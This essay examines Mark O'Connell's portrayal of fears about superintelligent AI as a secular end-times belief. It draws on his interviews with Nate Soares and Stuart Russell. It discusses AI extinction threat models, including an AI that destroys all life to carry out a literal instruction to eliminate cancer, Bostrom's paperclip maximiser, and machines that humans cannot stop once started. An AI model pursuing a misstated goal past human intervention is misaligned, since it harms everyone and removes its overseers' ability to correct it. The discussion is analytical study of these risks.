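# Mark O'Connell on AI existential risk as a secular form of religious end-times belief

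## Mark O'Connell, his book and the fear of superintelligent AI

Mark O'Connell (born 1979) is an Irish essayist and journalist. His first book, *To Be a Machine* (2017), reports on transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. One chapter covers researchers, some of them transhumanists, who fear that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, could wipe out humanity. O'Connell saw religious patterns among both the transhumanists and these researchers. He compared the fear of AI to an eschatology, a teaching about the end of the world, judgement and salvation. In the same chapter, he also wrote that the researchers might be right.

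### The author and his books

O'Connell came to the subject from literature, with a doctorate in English, an academic study of the novelist John Banville and book reviews for Slate behind him. He told Gaffney (2017), in *Transhumanism, immanence and existential risk*, that he had "no real grounding in science at all". In The Millions' *Mark O'Connell Doesn't Want to Be a Cyborg* (2017), he recalled worrying as he wrote that he had no grounds for judging how mad the ideas were. He felt instinctively that they were insane, but he lacked the training to take the arguments apart. He eventually decided that a literary sensibility might be what the topic needed. That seems right for much of the book. It leaves a gap on AI, though, because a critic can easily notice that a belief resembles an older story but is badly placed to check whether it is true.

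Years earlier, O'Connell had written a short magazine piece about transhumanism. He told Henderson in *The best books on Transhumanism* that the birth of his first child brought him back to the subject, because he had become anxious about how fragile life is and transhumanists proposed to do something about death. He was baptized Catholic but had no serious religious upbringing. While he worked on the book, though, he was also spending time with Catholic priests in Ireland for another project, which never appeared. He told The Millions that he probably saw the connections between the two because he was working on both at once.

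The book follows O'Connell's travels. He sat in on a meeting of the London Futurists, a transhumanist group, and talked to Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who argues for drugs and devices that improve the mind. He visited Alcor, an Arizona company that freezes the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Near Pittsburgh he met Tim Cannon, who implants electronic devices under his own skin, and he profiled Zoltan Istvan, who was running for US president on a promise to defeat death. He asked for an interview with Ray Kurzweil, the movement's best-known prophet, but never got one. For the chapter on AI he went to Berkeley, where he spoke to Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

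*To Be a Machine* won the Wellcome Book Prize in 2018 and, according to Penguin Random House's *Mark O’Connell*, the Rooney Prize for Irish Literature in 2019. For his next book, *Notes from an Apocalypse* (2020), O'Connell travelled to Chernobyl, New Zealand and survival bunkers in South Dakota. The book is less about technology, but he told Henderson that it continued the first because, in a way, he had already been writing about the apocalypse. *A Thread of Violence* followed in 2023. He also writes a regular opinion column for The Irish Times, often about AI, Elon Musk or the investor Peter Thiel. In September 2026 he used it to return to the question of whether AI will kill us, in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026).

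O'Connell told Henderson that he was less interested in whether transhumanists had the future right than in what their ideas reveal about the present: the fear of death, Silicon Valley and where capitalism is going. He wasn't trying to forecast the future, so he mostly declined to judge in the book how dangerous AI is.

### Three ideas that people run together

Michigan Public's *'To Be A Machine' Digs Into The Meaning Of Humanity* quotes O'Connell's summary of transhumanism as "a rebellion against human existence as it has been given". Transhumanists want never to die and to be as powerful in mind and body as future technology will allow. O'Connell thought these ideas had spread beyond the people who use the label. In Silicon Valley, he kept meeting people who had never called themselves transhumanists but warmed to the idea of merging with machines as soon as he described it.

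The movement's most radical hope is mind uploading, also called "whole brain emulation", the proposed copying of a person's mind from the brain into a computer. This hope rests on the view that a mind is a kind of pattern or program, so the same person could go on existing in different hardware. O'Connell found the prospect repellent, and told The Millions it was "a fate literally worse than death". It also reminded him of Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements that saw the material world as the flawed work of a lesser god and sought release from it through knowledge.

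The Singularity is a predicted point at which smarter-than-human machines change the world beyond what people can foresee. In Kurzweil's version, which he dates to 2045, humans merge with the machines. O'Connell's chapter contains two senses of the word. In *If Silicon Valley Types Are Scared of A.I., Should We Be?*, the extract Slate published, he first describes the Singularity as a bodiless existence as pure information, which is Kurzweil's hope combined with uploading. Later in the extract, Soares explains it as the point past which you expect to be unable to see. Someone can expect a Singularity in Soares's sense without looking forward to it.

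An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. In the extract, O'Connell defines it more narrowly as "absolute annihilation of the species", which leaves out a future in which people survive but can never recover what they had. The difference matters little for the argument about AI, because he and the people he interviewed mostly talked about extinction.

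The Singularity and extinction by AI both depend on the possibility of machines that outthink people, which is probably one reason people lump them together. The other reason is that, as O'Connell told Gaffney, a great many transhumanists have a visceral fear of AI alongside their optimism. But the fear does not depend on the hopes. A machine could be dangerous even if nobody ever copies a mind out of a brain, and uploading might one day work without superintelligence.

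People combine these ideas in different ways. Soares wanted to run his mind on something other than a biological brain and also expected AI to kill him. O'Connell told Gaffney that Musk thinks AI will make humans obsolete and proposes merging with it as the remedy, so his hope comes from his fear. O'Connell himself is the clearest example of someone drawn to one idea and not the others. He wrote that he could never get behind the Singularity because the idea that technology would redeem us clashed with everything he believed about our destructive species. The fear of extinction did suit his pessimism, although he "couldn't quite bring" himself to believe it.

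So a good objection to uploading, or to Kurzweil's predicted date, may not weaken the case for worrying about AI. Much of the religious material in *To Be a Machine* concerns escape from the body, and it applies far more to the transhumanists than to Russell.

### A small field with famous friends

O'Connell did this reporting around 2014 and 2015. Soares told him that fewer than ten people in the world were working full-time on AI safety, four of them in MIRI's building. Soares was arguing that the subject was neglected, and his figure depends on what he counted as safety work, but it gives an idea of how few people worked on the problem.

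In his extract, O'Connell listed four organisations substantially devoted to existential risk: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and the Future of Life Institute in Boston. The last had Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church and, "for some reason", the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman on its board of scientific advisers.

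The public had heard of the danger mainly through celebrities like these. Musk had called AI "our greatest existential threat", and Hawking had warned that success in building it might be the last event in human history. Thiel had complained that people thought too much about climate change and too little about AI, and Bill Gates could not understand why some people were unconcerned. Newspapers tended to print such remarks beside a picture of the killer robot from the *Terminator* films. O'Connell observed that these men were not AI experts as such. He was struck that the warnings came from the people who personified the culture's reverence for machines, when he would have expected them from Luddites or religious doomsayers.

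Most of the experts O'Connell could have consulted were unimpressed by warnings about superintelligent AI. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, the New Yorker's 2015 profile of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, reported that many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible, or thought they distracted from AI's more immediate benefits and moral problems. At the time, AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex".

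A small group with a terrible warning, rich patrons and little support from the relevant profession will look like a sect to most visitors, whether or not the warning is sound. The field was like that when O'Connell observed it, but it has since changed a good deal. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Will AI kill us all?* (2026) described fears of AI wiping out humanity as pervasive. A month later Soares, by then MIRI's president and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was well enough known for his retirement savings to make a headline, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

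### The argument as Stuart Russell gave it

Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, was an exception among the experts. He and Peter Norvig of Google wrote the textbook from which most university students learn AI. O'Connell had arrived thinking of films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer malfunctions and protects itself, and *Terminator*, in which conscious machines enslave or destroy their makers. Early in their meeting, Russell turned his screen round and had O'Connell read a passage from 1960.

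The passage was by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Wiener described a case in which people use a machine to achieve some purpose but cannot effectively interfere once it has started, because it acts so fast and irrevocably that they lack the information to step in before it has finished. He wrote that they had better be quite sure the purpose they put into such a machine is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

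The argument depends mostly on the second supposition. People give machines badly stated purposes all the time, and little harm comes of it because somebody notices the mistake and stops the machine. If nobody can stop it, the purpose has to be right from the start.

Russell said that the whole difficulty lies in stating a purpose exactly, and he illustrated it with King Midas. Midas wanted to be able to turn things into gold by touching them when he chose, but he asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and the god Dionysus granted that. His food turned to gold, then his drink, then his child. In O'Connell's retelling, the immediate cause of the king's grief was that he had not made his wish clear, though one could blame his greed. He left out the exceptions, as people usually do, because another person would have supplied them without being told.

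O'Connell then gives a modern example. Someone tells an immensely powerful AI to eliminate cancer once and for all. The AI calculates that the surest method is to destroy every species in which cells might divide out of control, and it does so before anyone realises the error. This kills every sentient creature on Earth, but it achieves the goal the user set, because there is no more cancer.

A machine clever enough to do this might well know what the user meant, but it would act on that knowledge only if engineers built it to do so. A tax lawyer can understand perfectly what parliament intended and still work from the wording. The obvious reply to Russell, that such a machine would know what people mean, is stronger as a prediction that engineers will learn to build machines that act on it. That would solve Russell's problem, but it wouldn't show that the problem was never real.

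The argument does not require an AI to be malicious or conscious. Russell insisted to O'Connell that he was talking about humans failing to say clearly what they want, not about machines that go rogue and form their own goals. O'Connell spoke more loosely to Gaffney, describing an AI that might "for whatever reason decide to wipe us out", much as humans have wiped out other species. In Russell's version, the reason is our unclear instructions, and the AI makes no hostile decision. Bostrom's best-known thought experiment makes the same point: an AI ordered to make as many paperclips as possible converts the entire planet into paperclips and the factories that produce them.

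The argument holds if engineers can build a machine that powerful, if its users give it a flawed purpose and enough reach to act on it, and if they then cannot intervene. In O'Connell's account, Russell did not say when this might happen or how likely it was. Each condition is a matter for computer science or politics, and a person could accept or dispute any of them without holding a view about God, the soul or life after death.

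But the argument reached O'Connell as the myth of King Midas, whose wish, granted by a god, ruins him, and the cancer story ends with a vastly powerful being emptying the world. He had wanted a technical explanation but heard a story about judgement. He was right that the argument resembled a religious story. He had to work out what follows from that resemblance if the argument is also a serious one about danger, and his critics and allies have debated this since.

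## How he compares the Singularity and AI risk to religion

O'Connell compared transhumanists and AI researchers to religious believers throughout *To Be a Machine* and in later essays. He likened mind uploading to Gnosticism, Kurzweil's Singularity to the Christian story of fall and redemption, and superintelligence to a returning God. The religious comparison fits uploading closely but fits the fear of AI much less well.

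### Uploading and the Gnostics

The book's passage on Gnosticism, which Mockingbird's *The New Gnosticism of the Transhumanists* quotes at length, begins with O'Connell hearing "the murmur of ancient ideas" beneath a conversation about future technologies. He thought of reincarnation and of the wish to free a person's essence from a decaying body, which he traced back at least as far as Gilgamesh. He attributed the comparison with Gnosticism to others, writing that transhumanism "is sometimes framed as" a revival of Gnostic heresies and quoting the British philosopher John Gray: "Gnosticism is the faith of people who believe themselves to be machines."

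O'Connell himself told Gaffney that transhumanists have much the same attitude to the body as the Gnostics, because they take the mind to be the truest part of a person and want to free it.

Gray's line comes from *The Soul of the Marionette* (2015), where he applies the charge of Gnosticism very widely. Law & Liberty quotes him as calling the faith that knowledge sets people free "the ruling illusion of modern mankind". By that definition most educated people are Gnostics, and the term no longer distinguishes transhumanists from anyone else.

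Gray made a narrower and better argument in *Dear Google, please solve death* (2017), his review of O'Connell's book. Transhumanists believe that people are essentially sparks of consciousness that can leave the flesh. Gray traced this idea to Platonism and Gnosticism and said it conflicts with scientific materialism. The Roman poet Lucretius, a genuine materialist, held that the mind is material and dies with the body. Gray added that an uploaded mind would not escape matter anyway, because it would run on computers, which depend on institutions that often break down. In the 1980s he had asked some Californian believers in freezing the dead how long it would take to revive them, and they said not much more than a century. When he asked how the bodies would have stayed frozen through the wars and the Depression of the previous hundred years or so, they looked at him blankly.

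The point about institutions is hard to answer, but the charge of contradiction, which O'Connell also made, is weaker. Dublin Review of Books' *Thinking Machines* (2017) quotes him on the "strange paradox" that uploading starts from an absolute materialism and ends by treating mind and matter as "separate, or separable". Those two words mean very different things. The Gnostics thought spirit and matter were separate, while someone who believes in uploading need only think that a mind can move from one piece of matter to another, as a song can move from a record to a tape. That may be wrong about minds, but it doesn't require an immaterial soul. Believers in uploading also don't have to think matter is evil, as the Gnostics did, because their objection is only that the body is poor hardware for a mind.

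The remaining likeness is one of attitude, an impatience with the body and a conviction that the real person is something else. *To Be a Machine*, a review in The Humanist, described the general charge of religion as rather conventional and the Gnostic comparison as closer to the truth. But O'Connell also gave a quite different explanation for the attitude, citing the computer scientist John Daugman, who traced a habit of explaining human beings through their most advanced machines. The ancients, who had pumps and fountains, talked about humours. Renaissance thinkers drew on clockwork, Freud drew on steam pressure, and people now draw on software. If Daugman is right, a programmer could come to think of the mind as a program without any influence from the Gnostics.

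### Kurzweil's Singularity and the Christian story

After publishing both of his books on the future, O'Connell returned to transhumanism in a New York Review of Books essay on *The Revolt Against Humanity*, by the critic Adam Kirsch. Kirsch grouped transhumanists with environmental thinkers who would like humanity to die out. He argued that both groups believe humanity's reign on Earth will end soon and that people should welcome this.

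O'Connell wrote that transhumanists expect technology to redeem "a fallen humanity", and he called Kurzweil "a kind of business casual John of Patmos", after the visionary of the Book of Revelation. Kurzweil's story resembles the Christian one of a fall into sin and death, a coming final crisis, and eternal life for the saved. In his version, people suffer from frail bodies and slow brains, the crisis comes when machines overtake them, and those who merge with the machines can live as long as they want.

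O'Connell turned to *On the Marionette Theater* (1810), an essay by the German writer Heinrich von Kleist, to explain how knowledge could undo the fall it caused. At the end of the essay, the narrator asks whether people must eat from the tree of knowledge again to return to innocence. His friend replies that of course they must, but that this is the last chapter in the history of the world. The exchange reminded O'Connell of the techno-utopians, who also want to escape the troubles of a technological species through more technology. His choice of essay again suggests Gray's influence. Prospect noted that Gray took the title of *The Soul of the Marionette* from the same essay, and O'Connell had told Henderson that Gray had already written very well about the Russian cosmists, an earlier movement that hoped to raise the dead through science.

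He also quoted the German philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, who wrote in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1944) that "enlightenment reverts to mythology". They meant that reason sets out to free people from myth but becomes a myth itself. For O'Connell the Singularity was a lurid example, in which scientific rationalism, pushed far enough, merges with faith. This is persuasive as a remark about a culture, but it can't help anyone decide whether computers will outthink people by 2045, and O'Connell did not claim that it could. He wrote that transhumanism interested him less as a set of predictions than "as a religious idea".

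He also did not think transhumanism was a religion. He told Henderson that it had no set dogma, no formal worship, and no god unless one counted AI. He made a partial exception for Kurzweil, whose work he could only read as religious mysticism. Kurzweil wants to turn the matter of the universe into an enormous computer, and O'Connell called this a "messianic vision" in which machine intelligence redeems the universe from its stupidity. Thomas Moynihan's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* describes a religious precursor to this idea: the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin argued that all of cosmic history was an unstoppable rise towards more potent forms of intelligence.

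O'Connell treated the Gnostic and Christian comparisons as interchangeable, but Gnostics hoped to escape the material world, while orthodox Christians expect God to renew it and raise the body. Kurzweil's vision has something of both, because he would leave biology behind and then fill the universe with intelligence.

### Superintelligence as a returning God

O'Connell's comparison of AI itself to God came out of his conversation with Soares in Berkeley. Soares said that if people built a superintelligence safely, they could hand over all further science to it. The machine would settle in days or minutes questions that had troubled researchers for centuries, and would also cure diseases. To O'Connell this sounded like a God who had long neglected his creation "making a triumphant return in the guise of a software". He described the machine as having "mysterious ways" and called the happy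 outcome "a state of digital grace".

The God in this passage is an AI that works, but Soares was afraid of one that doesn't, and said that "without people like us pushing this agenda, the default path is surely doom". O'Connell kept thinking about the words "default path" all morning. He later learned that programmers use them for the list of directories in which an operating system looks for the files it has to run. He decided that the phrase contained a whole view of reality, in which the world was a system of commands and rigorous logic would either destroy it or save it. To him, this was "exactly the sort of apocalypse", and exactly the sort of redemption, that a computer programmer would imagine.

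It is the best religious passage in the chapter, but it rests on a doubtful reading of the word "default", which ordinarily means whatever happens if nobody acts. Soares very probably meant it that way, since he had just said he was somewhat optimistic that the field would recognize the danger. Unlike a prophet's doom, which is fixed in advance, the one he described could still be avoided, and he had left Google to work on avoiding it.

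O'Connell's argument about "people like us" is stronger. He complained to Gaffney that whether the story ends in "heaven or hell", technology causes it, so only programmers can save the world. He saw this as an extension of Silicon Valley's belief that an app can save the world. It is fair to suspect the researchers of vanity, though people who write software would naturally worry about a danger that software creates.

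### The comparison feature by feature

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison more systematically than O'Connell did. In his article *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, the desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

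*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) compares religious apocalypses with the predictions of Moravec and Kurzweil. In texts such as Revelation and 2 Baruch, God will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer, found a new kingdom and give its inhabitants angelic bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil predict that evolution will soon overcome the limits of the body, and that people will live for ever as software in cyberspace. In the religious texts, God's plan guarantees the outcome. Kurzweil bases his guarantee on the "Law of Accelerating Returns", which holds that ordered systems such as human culture must grow exponentially.

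Geraci defined Apocalyptic AI by the hope of immortality through uploading, so his subject doesn't include the fear of extinction. The following comparison adds that fear and two features people usually associate with doomsday cults.

| Feature | Mind uploading | Kurzweil's Singularity | Extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent end of the present world | No | Yes, in 2045 | Possible, at an uncertain date |
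| Judgement of good and wicked | No | No | No, everyone dies alike |
| An elect with special knowledge | Weakly | Yes | Yes, on O'Connell's reading |
| Salvation | Yes, from death | Yes, for people and the universe | Not in the prediction itself |
| A new body | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the columns includes judgement, which is a major difference from Revelation. The machine in Russell's argument carries out an instruction regardless of what anyone deserves, though his story of King Midas can sound like a punishment. Soares expected AI to kill "all of us", himself included.

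The entry on salvation needs some defence, because Soares did expect wonderful things if people survived. Berliner Gazette's *Artificial Revelations Between Enchantment and Enhancement* points out that an eschatology is usually also a soteriology, a teaching about salvation, and O'Connell heard both from Soares in one conversation. But people can fear AI without expecting it to save them. If governments stopped companies from building superintelligence, people would still grow old and nobody would enter paradise. Some of those who worry about AI also count uploading among the dangers. *Against "AI risk"*, a post from the circle around MIRI, lists the possibility that an uploaded mind takes control of the world and creates a lasting outcome worse than people could otherwise have had.

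Most importantly, the researchers treat the end as something people can prevent, whereas believers waiting for the Last Judgement don't usually try to stop it. By 2024, Moynihan, a visiting researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, one of the four institutes on O'Connell's list, thought it "trite" to point out the religious parallels. He wrote that those who worry about AI safety and those who want to speed AI up both expect a historic threshold, but the first group emphatically wants to avert what lies beyond it.

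Researchers also tend to state the danger as a probability, and their figures run from a few per cent to near certainty. The highest estimates differ little from prophecy. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, announced in 2022 that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". He posted this on April Fool's Day, but wrote that it was obvious humanity would not solve the problem. Yet in their book three years later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares made the warning conditional and asked people not to build superhuman AI.

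### What a resemblance can prove

Even if the match were perfect, it would not follow that AI is safe. Calling a claim false only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. For example, in 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked how much this sort of theory resembled Genesis, but astronomers learned from leftover radiation that the universe did have a hot, dense beginning. Russell's argument could likewise resemble a religious story and still be correct.

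O'Connell mostly avoided the fallacy. He mentioned the Singularity's "considerable issues of plausibility" and its "obviously religious foundations" together, but as separate matters. Readers may still conflate them, because the word "religion" is not neutral in an argument about technology. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) observes that when the philosopher Émile Torres writes that a secular religion controls AI development, the term "is meant to arouse suspicion" that something only looks like science.

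That suspicion can be reasonable. A resemblance counts as evidence if it explains why people would hold a belief whether or not it were true. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 5%, then meets a group of clever people who are sure of it. If such a group would form in 90% of the worlds where the danger is real and in 10% of the worlds where it isn't, Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of those two figures, and the estimate should rise to about 32%. But if people love stories about the end so much that the group would also form in 80% of the safe worlds, the estimate should rise only to about 5.6%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument can cancel most of the weight of other people's conviction without giving any reason to lower the estimate below the original 5%.

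Geraci thought the hope of uploading minds came from the West's apocalyptic inheritance, and he offered Japan as a contrast, where Shinto and Buddhist ideas made it easier to welcome robots into everyday life. He also admitted that nobody could have predicted this hope from studying ancient Christianity, so the connection shows only in hindsight. His account concerns the hope of uploading rather than the fear of AI. To explain away the fear, a critic would have to show that people came to it through the same tradition, and would still have to deal with Russell's argument, which anyone can check step by step without trusting Russell.

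O'Connell had no training to check the steps of the argument, so he had to rely largely on his judgment of the people making it. He was right to ask why they believe what they do, but he should ask the same about both sides. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attack Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that no evidence could refute. They also run an AI company, and they open the essay by saying that critics expect their work to destroy the world. Running the company gives them an obvious motive for disbelief, though their argument may still be good.

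### The record of failed predictions

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay that a student first wrote for a religious studies class, argues that the long record of failed predictions of the world's end and the parallels with religion should lower the credibility of AI warnings, though the writer was unsure by how much. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky to Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who forecast disaster from overpopulation, and demands a date by which Yudkowsky would admit that he was wrong. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but grants that a serial doom-monger can "still be right".

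*Memetic Judo #1*, a reply written for people who defend AI-risk arguments, concedes that arguing from the record of past predictions of doom is valid induction but calls it weak, a naive extrapolation of a trend. How weak it is depends on which predictions one counts. A reader of *The AI Messiah*, a post that made the religious comparison, asked which failed claims its writer had in mind. Russell's argument has little in common with prophecies drawn from scripture, whose record is dismal. The record of warnings about new technology is mixed, and it includes cases like the Y2K bug, which programmers spent years fixing, so the warning looked silly when New Year's Day passed quietly. The demand for a date is also partly misplaced, because Yudkowsky and Soares predict what will happen if someone builds a superintelligence, and that can't be tested by waiting while nobody has built one.

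Nobody would survive to look back on a correct prediction of human extinction. Survivors will therefore find that every such prediction failed, whether the danger was always tiny or they were very lucky. Critics who cite this record of failed predictions would see the same record in either case.

This rejoinder is valid, but people often overstate what it shows. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but he should still suspect that they didn't mean to hit him. Long survival may likewise be some evidence that the world is fairly safe, though philosophers disagree about how much. The rejoinder also applies only to predictions of extinction. Many people lived to see that the famines Ehrlich predicted had not come on schedule, and forecasts that leave witnesses whether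 or not they come true are a fair test of a forecaster's skill.

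## Why he doubted his own disbelief, and what he wrote later

O'Connell met Nate Soares in Berkeley soon after Soares, then in his mid-twenties, had become MIRI's executive director. Soares predicted that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and said that people could no more foresee what it would do than a chimp can foresee what people will do. He and his colleagues were trying to prevent a machine that would use human beings as raw material for something it found more useful. He complained that thousands of person-years and billions of dollars were going into building AI, and almost nothing into making it safe.

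### How the comedy works

In O'Connell's account, Soares taps his "monkish skull" and explains that for now the only way to run a human being is "on this quantity of meat". He wears a "NATE THE GREAT" T-shirt and no shoes, with one plain blue sock and one white sock patterned with cogs and wheels. The office contains chairs, a whiteboard and a desk, which holds only a laptop and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The skull and the bare room suggest a monk in his cell with his scripture, and the T-shirt suggests a boy. Most readers will have decided what sort of person Soares is by the time he says that everyone is going to die.

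The scene is funny with little comment from O'Connell, but Soares's socks are no evidence that he was wrong. The extract also omits a detail that would have spoiled the comic effect. Soares had co-written a 2014 paper that introduced the term "AI alignment" for the problem of making increasingly capable AI systems behave as intended, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nate Soares*.

O'Connell focused on Soares's phrase "default path" and passed over his forecast that people would become much more worried after a couple more rapid steps in AI. That forecast has come true. More than 30,000 people later signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). This doesn't prove that AI will kill anyone, but Soares had at least expected people to respond to evidence.

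### "Mythologically right"

Near the end of the extract, O'Connell describes wavering about existential risk. At times the whole idea seemed to him "a narcissistic fantasy of heroism and control", in which programmers and entrepreneurs imagined that the fate of the species depended on them. He called it a "ludicrous binary eschatology", in which either bad code would destroy everyone or good code would save them. At other times he became convinced that he was the only one who was deluded, and that Soares was "absolutely, terrifyingly right".

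O'Connell goes from thinking the researchers are deluded to thinking he is, but reports no new fact or argument between the two moods. He explains the second by saying that the idea seemed, "if not quite plausible, on some level intuitively, poetically, mythologically right", because human beings had always built ingenious devices and destroyed things.

This is an odd kind of agreement, because an idea is mythologically right if it makes a fitting end to a story one already believes. O'Connell already believed one about an exceptionally destructive primate, and he had admitted that extinction by AI "appealed to my fatalistic disposition". A more cheerful person could have listened to Soares describe the cures for disease and found those mythologically right instead. So O'Connell was responding mainly to his own pessimism and only a little to the argument. He half admits this when he writes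 "not quite plausible", since he is withholding ordinary belief.

The feeling does contain a small argument, though. People have a long record of causing destruction with the things they build, which is a good reason to expect AI to do damage. It is a much weaker reason to expect extinction, since humanity has survived every invention so far. It also leaves out what is distinctive in Russell's argument, in which a machine kills everyone while carrying out a request that nobody meant that way. Most of the destruction in human history came from people using tools for purposes they actually had.

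A non-expert can also respond to a warning by trusting someone who knows more. In The Point's *Dispatches from the present*, a writer who also cannot judge the technology describes a friend who knows what AI systems can do and what is happening inside the companies. The writer decided to take the danger more seriously because the friend had often been right when the writer was wrong, and the friend's views were hard to dismiss as biased. O'Connell could have trusted Russell in this way. That would have given him a rough estimate of the danger, though it wouldn't have made him a believer, because most of Russell's colleagues disagreed at the time. He could have revised that estimate as the experts changed their minds, whereas a sense that something is mythologically right doesn't change with the evidence.

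### Logical steps and an insane conclusion

When the book came out, O'Connell told The Millions that he had been stuck for a long time on the fact that nothing he heard was "completely illogical", yet the end result was "always completely insane". Samuel Beckett's novels and plays had taught him that rationalism could be a tool of madness. He was talking about transhumanism in general, especially the hope of defeating death, but his reaction to Soares followed the same pattern.

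An argument whose steps all look sound can still reach a mad conclusion, because one step is wrong or because small doubts add up. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35%. So O'Connell could reasonably have found every step convincing and still disbelieved the conclusion. But while a 35% chance of living for ever should disappoint someone who was counting on it, a 35% chance that AI will kill everyone should horrify someone who has just heard of the danger. The instinct that a conclusion is crazy is therefore a fairly good reason not to rely on a promise, but a poor reason to ignore a warning.

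O'Connell tried to give the transhumanists a fair hearing. He said he "wanted to be won over", not just to have his scepticism confirmed. He shared their grievance about death. "It's bullshit that we have to die," he told The Millions, and he thought that almost all of human culture and religion was a way of dealing with the fear of death. His father, who was 73, suspected that the transhumanists might be onto something. Meeting Catholic priests for his other project probably made O'Connell quicker to notice devotion and less inclined to laugh at it. But all this sympathy was for people who hoped to escape death, and it was little help in judging people who thought that a machine was going to kill them.

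O'Connell told Vice that his own fear of AI was about work. He had a three-year-old son and wondered what the boy would do "when artificial intelligence takes all the jobs". He called AI an extinction-level event for the employment economy, though he thought climate change was probably still the most frightening thing around. The existential-risk people, he said, were "operating on a whole other level". Yet in the same interview he said that AI exceeding human capabilities was on the horizon. He thereby conceded a large part of Soares's case, which many AI researchers would not have done at the time.

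O'Connell explained why he didn't worry about AI killing everyone. Some people predicted that it would do so unless humans contained it, and that if humans succeeded, everyone would become disembodied intelligences. The second prospect seemed so hellish to him that he "couldn't even get around to worrying about the worst-case scenario". The joke is good and sincere, but disliking the idea of being uploaded doesn't give anyone less reason to worry about being killed.

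Readers have differed over what this approach achieves. The Millions' interviewer thought the book's characters "do come across as human", particularly Roen, a young man who gives up alcohol and sex to preserve his body for the bliss to come. The Humanist's reviewer was less impressed and thought the general comparison with religion conventional. These judgments are compatible, because O'Connell was very good at portraying people, but his conclusions about them were sometimes ones a sceptical reader would have guessed before opening the book.

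O'Connell's irony usefully exposes vanity that a technical reviewer would ignore, but it doesn't test the argument. Although he makes no jokes at Russell's expense and retells the cancer example fairly, he never says which step he rejects. He goes straight from the dead planet in that example to the narcissism of programmers. The chapter avoids being evasive because he then suspects himself as well, and leaves the argument intact for readers better equipped to judge it.

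### Fear of AI as fear of capitalism

When an interviewer for The Millions brought up Bostrom's paperclip machine, O'Connell responded by talking about capitalism. He said that if people value themselves by how much they can compute, they are "always going to lose to machines in the end", and that this was part of what disturbed him about capitalism's logic. He described the idea as "running in the background" of the book.

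O'Connell emphasized the role of capitalism in his essay for The New York Review of Books on Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity*. His example was Elon Musk, whose fear of obsolescence had led him to launch the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, with the long-term aim of "symbiosis with artificial intelligence". O'Connell thought that Musk was unconsciously expressing a fear of capitalism, which had benefited him more than almost anyone. He argued that workers and communities become obsolete because of how owners use technology in the interest of capital, not because of the technology itself.

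This argument is convincing about obsolescence. A firm that replaces its translators with software has made a business decision, and under other arrangements the translators might have kept their income and worked fewer hours. O'Connell also called it a "bizarre category error" to think that AI could make humanity itself obsolete, since people are worth more than their computing power. He compared Kurzweil and Musk to the villagers in Flann O'Brien's novel *The Third Policeman*, who ride bicycles so much that they are turning into them.

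None of this does much to answer the warning about extinction. The dodo was not obsolete, and sailors and their animals wiped it out anyway. A machine of the kind Russell described could kill people whose lives were worth a great deal, without any contempt for them. If anything, O'Connell's view of capitalism strengthens the warning, because companies that compete for profit have a reason to release a powerful system before anyone is sure what it will do, and to keep it running when someone wants to stop it.

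O'Connell also explained the fear of being wiped out as "a kind of sublimated horror at what we ourselves have done to the world". In his view, humans had used technology to tame and destroy nature, and it would be "a kind of poetic justice" if the same process wiped them out. It is hard to find anything that would count against this explanation. Thiel looks like a counterexample, because he was alarmed about the machines and relaxed about the climate. But O'Connell could reply that Thiel had sublimated his horror without noticing it, and the same reply would work for anybody.

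The explanation fits O'Connell himself better than it fits Thiel. In the book he had found extinction by AI "poetically" right because of what people do to the world. In the later essay he described that feeling as a symptom. The description seems to apply to his own earlier mood, though he doesn't make the connection.

O'Connell was harder on himself at the end of the essay. He wrote that the idea of an imminent apocalypse flatters people because it makes their own generation the protagonists of history. While he was writing *Notes from an Apocalypse*, a friend remarked that the end of the world must be a reassuring subject, since a writer could be confident that nothing was more pressing. O'Connell took this as an accurate charge of "intellectual vanity", which was much the same charge he had made against the programmers.

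### Those who welcome replacement

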